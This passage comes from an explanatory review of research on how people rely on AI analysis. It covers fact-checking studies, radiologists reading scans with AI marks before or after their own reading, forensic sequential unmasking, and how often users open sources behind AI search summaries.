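The groups are too small for either step to be reliable by itself. If the pattern is real, access to the source undoes less than half of the harm from a wrong AI explanation. People given both passages and explanations spent slightly longer per claim than those given passages alone, so they don't seem to have saved effort by reading less. This suggests that the AI's verdict anchored their judgement or steered their search, though the researchers did not record which passages people read.

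The answer options also matter. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants who distrusted an explanation but didn't know the truth could ask for more research. In the Wikipedia experiment, such participants had to choose between true and false, and half of their guesses would have matched the AI's answer. This may be one reason why people followed wrong explanations 65% of the time in the Wikipedia experiment but used wrong verdicts only about 36% of the time when they could ask for more research.

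The three experiments suggest that a source reduces overreliance when people use it. None compared reading the source first with reading the AI analysis first, so they don't show whether reading the source first would reduce overreliance further.

### Accuracy after the AI is gone

People who check one claim with AI will later meet others without it. Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, tested what they retain. Althea is a fact-checking system that the researchers built around gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They recruited 961 adults in the United States for four groups:

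- A ready summary: Althea gave a suggested verdict with supporting evidence and named sources.
- Guided exploration: people chose what to examine, such as the claim's origin, earlier fact-checks or the best arguments on each side, and Althea invited them to form a provisional judgement as they went.
- Their own search: people looked for evidence themselves, with whatever websites and tools they normally used.
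- Unrelated news: people read news articles and did no fact-checking.

About ten days later, the researchers tested those who returned, this time without Althea.

| Accuracy | First session | Same claims, later | New claims, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready summary | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Guided exploration | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Own search | 73.2% | – | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |

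In the first session, people with an accurate AI did better than people who searched for themselves, as the break-even calculation would predict. The claims suited Althea because professional fact-checkers had already investigated nearly all of them and it could retrieve their conclusions. An AI system might do much worse on a new rumour.

Guided exploration was no better than the ready summary, either during use or afterwards. The guided group did not have to read original sources. Althea found and condensed the evidence, so people mostly chose which piece of AI analysis to read next. This may be why doing some of the work did not help them learn more. The paper also describes this condition inconsistently. It first says that guided exploration withholds the verdict, but later refers to a verdict that people received after reviewing the evidence. If they did receive one, it is less surprising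 that they performed like the summary group.

Ten days later, both AI groups still did 8 or 9 points better on the claims they had already checked than the group that had only read the news. On new claims, they did no better or worse than that group, so they had apparently learned some answers but not how to find answers themselves.

Churina and colleagues cite a month-long study by Rani and colleagues (2026) with a similar pattern. Conversations with an AI system immediately improved participants' judgement of news, but four weeks later participants were less accurate without it. Only 67 of the 105 participants finished the study.

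The most striking figure in the Althea table is the 77.1% for people who had done their own search. Churina and colleagues interpret it as evidence that unaided practice builds a lasting skill, while AI assistance improves accuracy only while people have it. They connect this to research finding that people remember information better when they produce it themselves.

The evidence for that interpretation is weaker than the size of the gap suggests. The researchers recruited the search group separately, after the other three, instead of assigning everyone at random. Only 45.8% of the search group came back for the later test, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups, and those who returned may have been the most motivated or capable. Churina and colleagues report that the search group stays ahead even after a pessimistic adjustment for dropouts, but that adjustment can't correct for differences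 between people who joined at different times.

It would also be remarkable if one short session of searching, without feedback on whether the answers were right, raised accuracy on unfamiliar claims by 16 points. The instructions for that session allowed any tool, which could include a chatbot, and the researchers did not log what people consulted. If some participants kept looking things up during the later test, their scores would reflect the value of searching rather than a learned skill. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to search or use AI during the same period, then record what they open when the new claims appear.

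## What radiologists and forensic examiners see first

For decades, radiologists have used software that marks suspicious spots on scans, usually in one of two ways. In second reading, the radiologist reads the images herself before she sees the AI results. In concurrent reading, the results are on the screen while she reads. Here, the images are the source, and the marks, scores and labels are the AI analysis.

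### Second and concurrent reading

In second reading, a radiologist looking for nodules (small, roundish growths) in a CT scan of the lungs first searches the unmarked scan and notes what she finds. She then switches on the AI's marks, looks at the ones she hadn't noted herself and decides whether to add them to her report. In concurrent reading, the marks are there when she opens the scan. She can still search the whole lung before looking at them, but she can also go straight to them.

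*Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (Gleeson, Revel and colleagues, 2023), a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, reports that several studies found concurrent reading faster than second reading, with slightly worse performance. The faster reading and the worse performance probably have the same cause. Second reading takes as long as an unaided reading plus the time needed to check the AI's marks. Concurrent reading can be faster than an unaided reading only if the radiologist spends less time on something, most likely the unmarked part of the scan. If the AI missed a nodule there, she is then more likely to miss it too.

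Radiologists find more nodules with second reading than they do alone, but according to the guide, experienced radiologists regard it as a "time-thief" because they have to sort through false marks after finishing their own reading. The fastest arrangement would be for radiologists to check only what the AI had marked. In 2023 no system was licensed for that use, though Gleeson and colleagues worry that young radiologists on call might work that way anyway.

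An experiment on mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast screening, shows the drawback of concurrent reading. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had three breast radiologists assess images of 758 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists read the images first without AI and then, six weeks later, with concurrent AI.

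| | Radiologists without AI | Radiologists with concurrent AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer correctly identified | 81% | 75% | 69% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 67% | 86% | 96% |
| Average reading time | 21 seconds | 13 seconds | – |

The radiologists became faster and moved towards the AI on both measures. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had caught without it and caught 16 they had missed. They also sent far fewer healthy women for unnecessary tests. The AI's threshold was suited to ordinary screening, where cancer is rare and a negative reading is usually right, so it was poorly suited to a set of images in which half the women had cancer.

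All the radiologists did the session without AI first, so some of the gain in speed may come from practice. The experiment also tested only concurrent AI, with no second-reading group, so it doesn't show whether these radiologists would have kept the 39 cancers if they had read the images before seeing the marks.

### A provisional reading before the AI's

*Who Goes First?* directly compares the two arrangements. Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, to decide which of 33 possible findings were present in each of 40 dog X-rays. Eleven saw the image and the AI's results together. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before revealing the AI's results, and could then revise it. The AI gave a percentage for each finding and marked those at 60% or higher with a red triangle.

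The vets' final diagnoses matched the AI on 91% of findings when they saw its results from the start and on 89% when they diagnosed first. The difference looks small because most findings are absent in most dogs, and people and AI almost always agree about those. When the AI flagged a finding, vets who saw its results from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who diagnosed first.

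The triangles allow a sharper test because a finding the AI rated at 59% is much like one it rated at 60%, but only one of them gets a triangle.

| Share of findings that vets reported | AI visible from the start | Provisional diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| AI rating of 55–59%, no triangle | 20% | 25% |
| AI rating of 60–65%, triangle | 48% | 40% |

Reporting rose by 28 points among the vets who saw the triangle early and by 15 points among those who diagnosed first. The second group had made nearly all their diagnoses before any triangle appeared, so the findings themselves must account for much of their rise. The 13-point difference between the groups is therefore a better estimate of the effect of seeing the triangle early than the full 28 points.

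Fogliato and colleagues took the correct answers in their experiment from a majority vote of 10 to 13 radiologists, so they used the findings on which radiologists seldom disagree to compare performance when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

| Accuracy | AI visible from the start | Provisional diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Anchoring would produce this pattern, although with so few vets the 4-point difference could easily be chance. On these figures, showing vets the AI's analysis from the start gives higher overall accuracy if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. It was right on 94% of all the findings, so at least with this AI system, the vets were slightly less accurate overall when they didn't see its analysis from the start.

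Accuracy is a poor measure here, though. Only 7% of the findings were present, so a vet who reported nothing would have scored 93%, better than either group (91% and 90%). The groups missed almost the same share of the findings that were present, 16% and 17%.

Once the vets had recorded a diagnosis, they hardly ever changed it. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those where they and the AI disagreed. Committing to an answer seems to have affected them very differently from the lay people in the courtroom experiments, who gave up correct verdicts easily. The vets may have been attached to their diagnoses or trusted their training more than a new tool. The interface also made it easy to leave a diagnosis unchanged, since it did not ask them to respond to each disagreement.

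The order may also have affected how the vets handled disagreements with the AI. For each finding, they said whether they would ask a colleague for a second opinion in their daily work. When they saw a finding that the AI had not flagged, vets who had the AI's results from the start would have asked in 11% of cases, compared with 6% for those who diagnosed first. For findings that need immediate care, the figures were 22% and 9%. Fogliato and colleagues take this as a sign that vets who had the AI's results from the start considered them more seriously. The estimates are very uncertain, because some vets never asked for a second opinion. If the pattern is real, radiologists who diagnose first may lose one benefit of AI, its warning that a case is worth discussing.

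The AI had the least effect on critical findings, where a mistake would do the most harm. When the AI flagged a critical finding, the two groups reported it 67% and 65% of the time. For other findings, the rates were 76% and 65%. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, but the result fits the vets' comments that the AI mainly helped them notice minor things.

Vets who made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's results took about as long per image as those who saw the results from the start (an average of 191 and 189 seconds), although times varied so much that a moderate difference could have gone undetected. The vets who diagnosed first often spent very little time on the AI's results, so the extra step added little time but was also nearly useless. They called the AI helpful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, and rated it much lower for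 speed. If a clinic introduced second reading, its radiologists might click past the AI's results too.

### Radiologists' own information

A radiologist usually has information about the patient that the AI lacks, such as symptoms, temperature and laboratory results. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) measured how much this information helps. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays in four conditions: the image alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. Five experienced chest radiologists provided the reference answers.

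The AI's predictions were more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Seeing those predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, even though their estimates moved towards the AI's. Seeing the clinical history did improve it. The predictions improved performance when the AI was very confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. They also helped when the radiologists were unsure and did harm when the radiologists were confident. These gains and losses cancelled out in the average.

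Agarwal and colleagues attribute the pattern to two mistakes. Radiologists give the AI too little weight, and they double count the evidence it shares with their own reading of the X-ray. The harm comes from double counting. The researchers show that underweighting alone cannot do harm, since a person who uses some of the AI's information is still better off than one who uses none.

Their solution avoids the question of order. If radiologists combine the two kinds of information badly, a hospital can stop asking them to do so in most cases. The AI would decide some cases alone, radiologists would decide others without seeing its predictions, and only a minority would go to a radiologist who sees them. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases should be handled this way. The calculation leaves out legal barriers to letting AI decide alone, and it treats an expert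 panel's opinion as the truth because most chest conditions have no definitive test.

The experiment doesn't settle whether radiologists should read the X-ray before seeing the AI's prediction. In one design, radiologists always assessed a patient without AI before assessing the same patient with it. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order in which radiologists worked through the conditions affected the quality of their diagnoses, but they did not compare radiologists who saw the prediction before the X-ray with those who saw it afterwards.

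### False marks and experience

In most studies of concurrent reading, radiologists choose when to look at the AI's marks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which radiologists were told to examine the marks before the original images. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery, and one that bursts in the brain can kill or disable the patient. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. Half of the scans had a false mark, usually on a harmless loop or a widening where a vessel branches off.

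| Radiologists | Rated the falsely marked spot "certainly" normal without AI | The same spot with AI | Average reading time without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a year in neuroradiology | 63% | 23% | 228 seconds | 164 seconds |
| Board-certified radiologists | 60% | 47% | 157 seconds | 126 seconds |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 63% | 63% | 154 seconds | 118 seconds |

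The false marks strongly influenced the beginners but had no visible effect on the neuroradiologists. The beginners also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the 30 false marks they assessed, compared with 9 when they assessed the same spots without AI.

Beginners gained the most from the AI's correct marks. They found 69% of the aneurysms without AI and all of them with it. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, although in such a small study this drop could be due to chance. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common aneurysms are. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of people have one, and that an AI system detects 91.2% of aneurysms and correctly clears 83.5% of healthy people. In a group of 1,000, the system would then mark about 18 people who have an aneurysm and 162 who don't, so only one in ten marked patients would have the disease.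 The published figure of 11.3%, or one in nine, appears to be the ratio of true to false positives.

Only three radiologists at each level took part, so individual differences could explain part of the contrast. The researchers had also shown them five correct AI results first, to build their trust. The study compares AI-first reading with no AI, so the beginners might have followed the false marks just as readily if they had read the scans on their own first. It also included no scans on which the AI had missed an aneurysm, the error that should most mislead someone who looks only at the marked areas. Many of the radiologists said they trusted the software to miss very little.

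### When the AI is the first of two readers

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. This is called double reading and is different from second reading with AI. Replacing the first radiologist with an AI system would halve the human readings, but the remaining radiologist might follow the AI's mistakes.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested this with mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI system each did a first reading and drew boxes around suspicious areas. Four other radiologists then read the same images with one first reader's boxes visible, and could accept, dismiss or add to them. The boxes came at random from either the AI or a person, and the second reader was sometimes told which.

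| | AI read first | Person read first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first reading | 74.0% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy of the final decision | 80.8% | 85.0% |
| Cancers detected in the final decision | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Healthy breasts cleared in the final decision | 79.5% | 83.6% |

The second readers made up for much, but not all, of the AI's weaker first reading. Sossavi and colleagues estimate that, in a population where 0.6% have cancer, 208 of every 1,000 women would be recalled for further tests if the AI reads first, compared with 168 if a person does.

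Sossavi and colleagues then compared cases matched for the accuracy of the first reading. The odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high after an AI reading as after a human one. They conclude that radiologists overturn a wrong AI opinion more readily than a wrong human one, mainly by dismissing the AI's false alarms. This goes against the idea that people defer to machines.

The AI's mistakes may also have been easier to recognise. Second readers dismissed 63% of its boxes around large benign calcium deposits, which radiologists know well, but only 21% of those around benign masses. Human first readers seldom make such easy mistakes, so the ones they do make are harder to recognise. To separate this effect from scepticism towards AI, the researchers would have to show two radiologists the same wrong box, telling one it came from an AI and the other it came from a colleague.

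The disclosure results come closer to such a test. The paper reports that second readers corrected more errors when they knew who had read first, at a rate of 19.1% compared with 13.6% when they didn't. These rates are hard to reconcile with the paper's counts, in which second readers corrected 213 of 446 first-reader errors, or 48%. The rates also appear to combine human and AI first readers, so they don't show that being told the first reader was an AI made anyone more critical.

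Scepticism also led second readers to dismiss cancers that the AI had correctly marked. This happened in 13 readings, whereas no second reader dismissed a cancer that a person had marked. The dismissed cancers were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, and these dismissals are one reason why the AI-first arrangement caught fewer cancers.

The study can show how radiologists treat an AI's opinion compared with a colleague's, but not how they would have read the images without either, because all the second readers saw someone else's boxes as they read.

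### Tags before reading and alerts after it

Germany's national screening programme has given radiologists some AI results before they read the mammograms and held others back. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either found something suspicious, they and a head radiologist discussed the case and decided whether to recall her.

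Radiologists could use their usual software or a viewer from the company Vara, with which some of the researchers were affiliated. In the Vara viewer, the AI sorted examinations into three groups:

- If it was confident that an examination was normal, it put a "normal" tag in the worklist, where the radiologist saw it before opening the images. This happened with 57% of examinations.
- If it found an examination highly suspicious, it showed nothing at first. When the radiologist judged the images normal, a "safety net" alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and she had to confirm or change her decision. The AI rated about 1.5% of examinations this suspicious.
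- For the rest, it gave no result.

The tags are AI-first, and the alerts are a form of second reading with prior commitment, limited to cases where the radiologist and the AI strongly disagree. This removes most of the extra work of second reading, since a radiologist who has already spotted the problem never sees the alert. The AI can still influence her before she reads, because she can infer from a missing tag that it was not confident the images were normal.

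| What happened with the safety net | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI found the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist judged it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed her decision | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for tests | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

Radiologists changed their minds after almost half of the alerts, far more often than the vets did when they disagreed with their AI. This may be because the alerts were rare, showed where to look and required an answer. The 204 cancers were 12% of those found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say the programme would have missed them without the alerts, although the other radiologist reading the same images might have caught some. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were cancers.

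After statistical adjustment, the programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one radiologist used the Vara viewer and 5.7 when neither did, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about equal, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the viewer and 38.3 without it.

### How the choice of viewer complicates the results

The radiologists chose which viewer to use for each examination, and they could see the "normal" tags before they chose. Some read all the tagged examinations in the Vara viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the usual software could enlarge all four images at once, and because notes made in different viewers did not display well together when colleagues met to discuss a case.

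As a result, the AI group had a higher proportion of examinations that the AI considered normal (59.4%, compared with 53.3% in the control group) and a lower proportion of women likely to have cancer. A simple comparison of the groups would understate the AI's ability to find cancers.

Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by estimating the probability e that an examination would end up in the AI group, given who read it and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. They then used overlap weighting, which in its usual form gives these weights:

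- examinations in the AI group: 1 − e
- examinations in the control group: e

If a pair of radiologists nearly always used the Vara viewer for tagged examinations, so that e was 0.95, each of those examinations in the AI group would have a weight of only 0.05. Most of the weight goes to examinations where the probability of using the Vara viewer was closest to 50%.

Before the adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers and 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women, compared with 6.0 and 38.4 in the control group. The claim that AI found more cancers without more recalls depends on the adjustment. Eisemann and colleagues tested it in several ways, including a placebo analysis with no real AI effect, which produced a difference of only 0.8%. But the adjustment distinguishes only between tagged and untagged examinations. If radiologists moved the most worrying untagged examinations to their usual software,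 the control group would still have too many cancers, and the estimate would understate the AI's benefit. Other unrecorded habits could bias the estimate the other way.

The tags might also make radiologists less vigilant. The AI classified the control group's examinations too, without showing anyone the result, so we can compare the examinations it classified as normal in each group. Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 such examinations in the AI group and 25 among 107,164 in the control group, or 13 and 23 per 100,000. We would expect this difference if a "normal" tag led some radiologists to look less carefully. But the cancer counts are very small and the rates are unadjusted, and 10 extra missed cancers per 100,000 would be far fewer than the safety net seems to have found.

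Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged examinations and 67 on untagged ones. Some of that difference would exist without any tags, because normal images are easier to read. The researchers could not measure reading times in the control group, so they don't know how much time the AI saved.

Hospitals can also end up using both orders because of staffing. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* describes a hospital where trainees saw the AI's results for brain scans immediately during the day. At night, they wrote their preliminary reports without the AI's results, and a senior radiologist added those results the next morning.

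### What jurors think of the order

A radiologist who overrules a correct AI may have to defend herself in court. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment in which 282 people read about a patient with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug, and the bleeding caused irreversible brain damage.

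A study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026 tested two versions of a case involving a patient and a radiologist. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient. When she had read it without the AI and then again with it, 52.9% did. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* presents the study as evidence about how AI should fit into clinical work.

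The radiologist who read the scan before seeing the AI's analysis also read it twice, so participants may have given her credit for independent judgement or simply for extra effort. A version in which she read the scan twice with the AI's analysis visible both times would separate these explanations. The participants also decided alone after reading a short text, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case.

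An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers suggests that information about the AI's mistakes can also protect radiologists from liability. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that when both the AI and the radiologist had missed a bleed, half the participants sided with the patient. The share fell to a third when participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

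Bernstein, one of the researchers, told AJMC (2026) that practices must weigh the extra time of reading twice against the lower liability when the radiologist misses something. Lower liability doesn't necessarily help patients. In the jury experiment, reading first protected a radiologist who had rejected correct advice, and the veterinary study suggests that people who diagnose first reject correct advice slightly more often. Legal worries can also lead people to act on the AI's output. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up on the AI's marks even when they doubted there was an aneurysm.

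### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic examiners have a similar problem that predates modern AI. They compare a trace from a crime scene, such as a smudged fingerprint, with a reference sample from a suspect. Both are sources, but the examiner learns from the suspect's clear print what to look for in the unclear one.

In 2004 the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon who had nothing to do with the attack. A computer search had put his print fourth on a list of 20 candidates. The Inspector General of the US Justice Department later concluded that, after finding real similarities, the examiners began to see details in the Madrid print that were only in Mayfield's.

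Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed a safeguard for DNA evidence. The analyst interprets the trace and writes down her conclusions before she sees any suspect's profile. She may learn the profiles of people whose DNA she would expect to find, such as the victim, before she learns the suspect's. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, extended the idea to fingerprints and other comparisons under the name linear sequential unmasking. For a fingerprint, it works like this:

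1. The examiner studies the trace alone, marks its features and records how confident she is in them.
2. She sees the suspect's print and compares the two.
3. She may go back and revise her description of the trace, but only within limits, and the record shows what she changed and when.

This combines source-first order with prior commitment. The examiner commits to what she sees in the trace rather than to whether it matches, so she has less reason to defend a conclusion than if she had given a provisional verdict.

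The most disputed question is how far examiners should be allowed to revise their marks after seeing the reference print. In *Changes in Latent Fingerprint Examiners' Markup Between Analysis and Comparison*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2015) had 170 examiners mark the features of a trace before comparing it with a reference print and again during the comparison. The examiners changed their marks in 90.3% of the cases in which they declared a match. In the one false match, the examiner had added almost all of the matching features after seeing the reference print.

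Supporters of strict limits on revisions can point to the false match, where the reference print seems to have influenced what the examiner saw. Examiners who oppose the limits can reply that most of the revised matches were correct, and that a clear print can draw attention to real features they had overlooked. Forbidding revisions would lose that information. Recording them is a compromise, since it lets a reviewer see how much of a match depends on features the examiner noted only after the comparison began.

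Dror and Kukucka (2021) proposed a broader version in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded*. The original procedure only works when there is a trace and a reference sample to compare, but an investigator at a crime scene may have no reference sample and still hear that the death was a suicide. In the expanded version, every examiner records a first impression from the evidence alone before hearing about the context. The examiner then receives further information in an order that depends on how objective it is, how relevant to the decision, and how strongly it might bias them. A witness's opinion about who committed the crime would come late or not at all.

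After the Mayfield case, the FBI began requiring fingerprint examiners to document their analysis of a trace before they see a suspect's print. An expanded version of this procedure, in which someone else reads the case file and decides what the examiner may see, is harder to adopt because a small laboratory may not have a person to spare. Deciding what is relevant also takes expertise, and a pathologist may need to know the circumstances of a death to interpret an injury. The evidence for these procedures comes mainly from experiments showing that context influences examiners. This is weaker evidence than a trial showing that laboratories make fewer errors after adopting them.

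### The order of a fingerprint list

An examiner who describes the trace first can still be influenced by what a computer suggests afterwards. When police have no suspect, a program searches a database and returns a list of candidates, usually with the most similar print at the top. The examiner then compares the trace with the prints on the list.

Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, tested whether the ranking itself affects experts. As part of their normal casework, 23 fingerprint examiners received 3,680 lists of 15 candidates each, for a total of 55,200 comparisons. The researchers changed the position of the matching print so it wasn't always where the program would have put it.

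The matching print's position in the ranked list affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive. False matches were more likely near the top of the list, and they occurred even when the correct print was further down. The prints were the same wherever they appeared, so the examiners must have been responding to the ranking. They believed they were doing ordinary casework, so the objection that people behave differently in experiments applies less to this result than to most.

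It is reasonable for an examiner to trust the top of the list, since the program usually puts the match there. This habit does harm when two people have very similar prints, because a large database is likely to contain such a lookalike and the program will rank it highly. A laboratory could shuffle the list and hide the similarity scores so that the examiner judges every candidate on the prints alone. She would then have to check about half the list, on average, before reaching the match, and she would lose the information in the ranking.

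## How often people open the sources

A radiologist using AI still has the scan in front of her, but someone who asks a search engine or a chatbot usually gets an AI answer with links to the sources, and can finish without opening any of them. Usage records show how often people open these links. Most of the evidence is about members of the public, and the rest is about researchers and students searching for scientific papers.

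### Google searches with and without a summary

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyses the browsing of 900 American adults, who let an app record the pages they visited in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 (18%) produced an AI Overview summary.

| What people did after visiting a results page | With an AI summary | Without one |
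|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked on a link inside the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

In most of the other cases they searched again or went to a different site.

The two columns contain different kinds of search. Google produced a summary for 60% of searches that began with a word like "who" or "why", but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. People who ask a question want an answer and may click less, with or without a summary, than people who type a shop's name to find its website. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) adjusted the same data for the wording of the search and each person's habits. The differences between the columns remained, though the researchers make no causal claim.

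Their coefficients suggest that the gap is narrower for questions. After a search for a couple of keywords, the odds of clicking on a result were about half as high when there was a summary, and the odds of ending the session were 1.6 times as high. For a ten-word question, the odds of clicking were only about 20% lower and the odds of ending the session about 30% higher. These figures are rough because some of the coefficients are uncertain. The migraine researcher would type something closer to the ten-word question.

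Pew Research Center inferred clicks by rerunning every search in April and checking whether the next page a person had visited matched a link on the April results page. If Google had dropped a link by then, a click on it was counted as leaving Google for another site. The method also covered only the first three links in each summary. The true click rates were therefore probably higher.

### Removing the summaries

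Hiding the summaries from randomly chosen people can avoid the problem of comparing different searches. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, did this in the experiment that ProMarket described. Their 1,065 participants, all in the United States, installed a Chrome extension and used it for two weeks. For one group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A control group saw Google as usual.

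When a search triggered an AI summary, people who saw the summary clicked on an average of 0.38 unpaid results, 38% fewer than the 0.61 among people who didn't see it. People clicked on nothing in 72% of searches with summaries and 54% without, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Overviews Cut Clicks Without Satisfaction Gain*. When a search triggered no summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the summaries caused the difference.

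Agarwal and Sen have since revised the reduction to 39.8%. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* reports that they also switched the groups after the first two weeks. Clicks fell among people who began to see summaries and rose among people who stopped seeing them. The paper has not been peer reviewed, but this reversal is hard to explain by anything other than the summaries.

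The relative drop is close to the one in the Pew data, where the click rate fell by almost half, but the absolute rates are far apart. With a summary on the page, 28% of searches in the experiment led to a click, compared with about 9% in the Pew data. The experiment included only active users of Chrome on desktop computers, and its extension recorded clicks as they happened. We therefore know more about how much a summary reduces clicking than about how often people click.

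In the revised paper, about 18% of visits ended within 10 seconds whether or not people had summaries, and time spent on the sites was similar. This counts against the claim by Google's head of search that the summaries mainly remove "bounce clicks", visits that people abandon almost at once. Visits fell mainly in searches for information, with no measurable change when people wanted a particular website or wanted to buy something.

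Links inside the summaries did little to make up for this. They accounted for about 8% of clicks, according to Agarwal and Sen's *How To Preserve the Online Information Ecosystem*.

With or without the summaries, people were equally satisfied and found information equally easy to find. Over 95% of those whose summaries were removed noticed no change. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the summaries take visitors away from websites without measurably improving the search experience. They did not test what people had learned, so the experiment can't show whether those who clicked more were better informed.

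In a second experiment, reported in Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks*, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Northeastern University tracked 1,100 people for a week. As in the first experiment, hiding the summaries increased clicks without any detectable loss in user experience. Google changed the code of its results pages during that week, so the extension hid only 51.1% of the summaries, and the measured increase is probably smaller than the true effect.

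A more recent SparkToro analysis, cited in UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, found that up to 68% of American Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click through to a website. The figure covers searches of every kind, including those for the weather or a phone number, which often ended on the results page before AI summaries existed, so it doesn't show how much AI contributed.

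### A newspaper's own archive

Readers of The Washington Post opened cited sources much more often. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 37,561 people who searched the newspaper's website in October and November 2024. Some got only the usual list of articles, while others also got an AI answer above the list that cited up to five articles. With the AI answer, the share of searches followed by a click on the ordinary list fell by 21 percentage points, but the share followed by a click on a cited article rose by 14 points.

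Readers with AI answers opened 18% fewer articles per search, but they searched 29% more often, so each opened 6% more articles in total (0.82 × 1.29 = 1.06). In Agarwal and Sen's experiment the number of searches did not change, so fewer clicks per search meant fewer visits overall. The difference could be because the newspaper's readers had come to a site that publishes articles, or because the cited articles were on that same site. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

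Lee and colleagues also report that readers with AI answers consumed 82% more information, but that figure counts every answer on the screen, whether or not anyone read it. The 6% increase better measures how much more people turned to the sources.

### References in chatbots

The evidence on chatbots is thinner. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to put questions to nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, and to judge whether the answers were accurate. Without giving any instructions about the references, they recorded how often students hovered over or clicked on one. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Students' satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5.

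The students had been told to assess accuracy, so they had more reason to check sources than most users do. The main text does not specify whether the click rates are shares of references or of answers. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so a 12% rate could mean that students opened about one source per answer, which is a fair amount of checking, or that they opened no sources for 88% of answers.

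Ouyang and Narechania suggest that high satisfaction combined with little checking may indicate a "trust gap". Satisfaction stayed high even for systems with poor references, such as Qwen, some of whose citations were irrelevant or inaccurate. But an answer can be correct even when its citation is bad, and the published results don't show how often the answers were wrong. The study is best treated as preliminary because it involved only 12 students and tested systems from mid-2025.

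People also left most links unopened in the larger experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Melumad and Yun. But more than half of Warren and colleagues' participants opened every document when the documents were on the same page.

### Researchers looking for papers

People who search the scientific literature usually need the papers themselves, so one might expect them to open sources more often. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, analysed over 200,000 queries to Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. The logs run from February to August 2025 and cover two tools:

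- PaperFinder returns a ranked list of papers, with a short AI summary of why each is relevant.
- ScholarQA writes a report in sections. Clicking on a citation opens a card with excerpts from the paper that support the statement.

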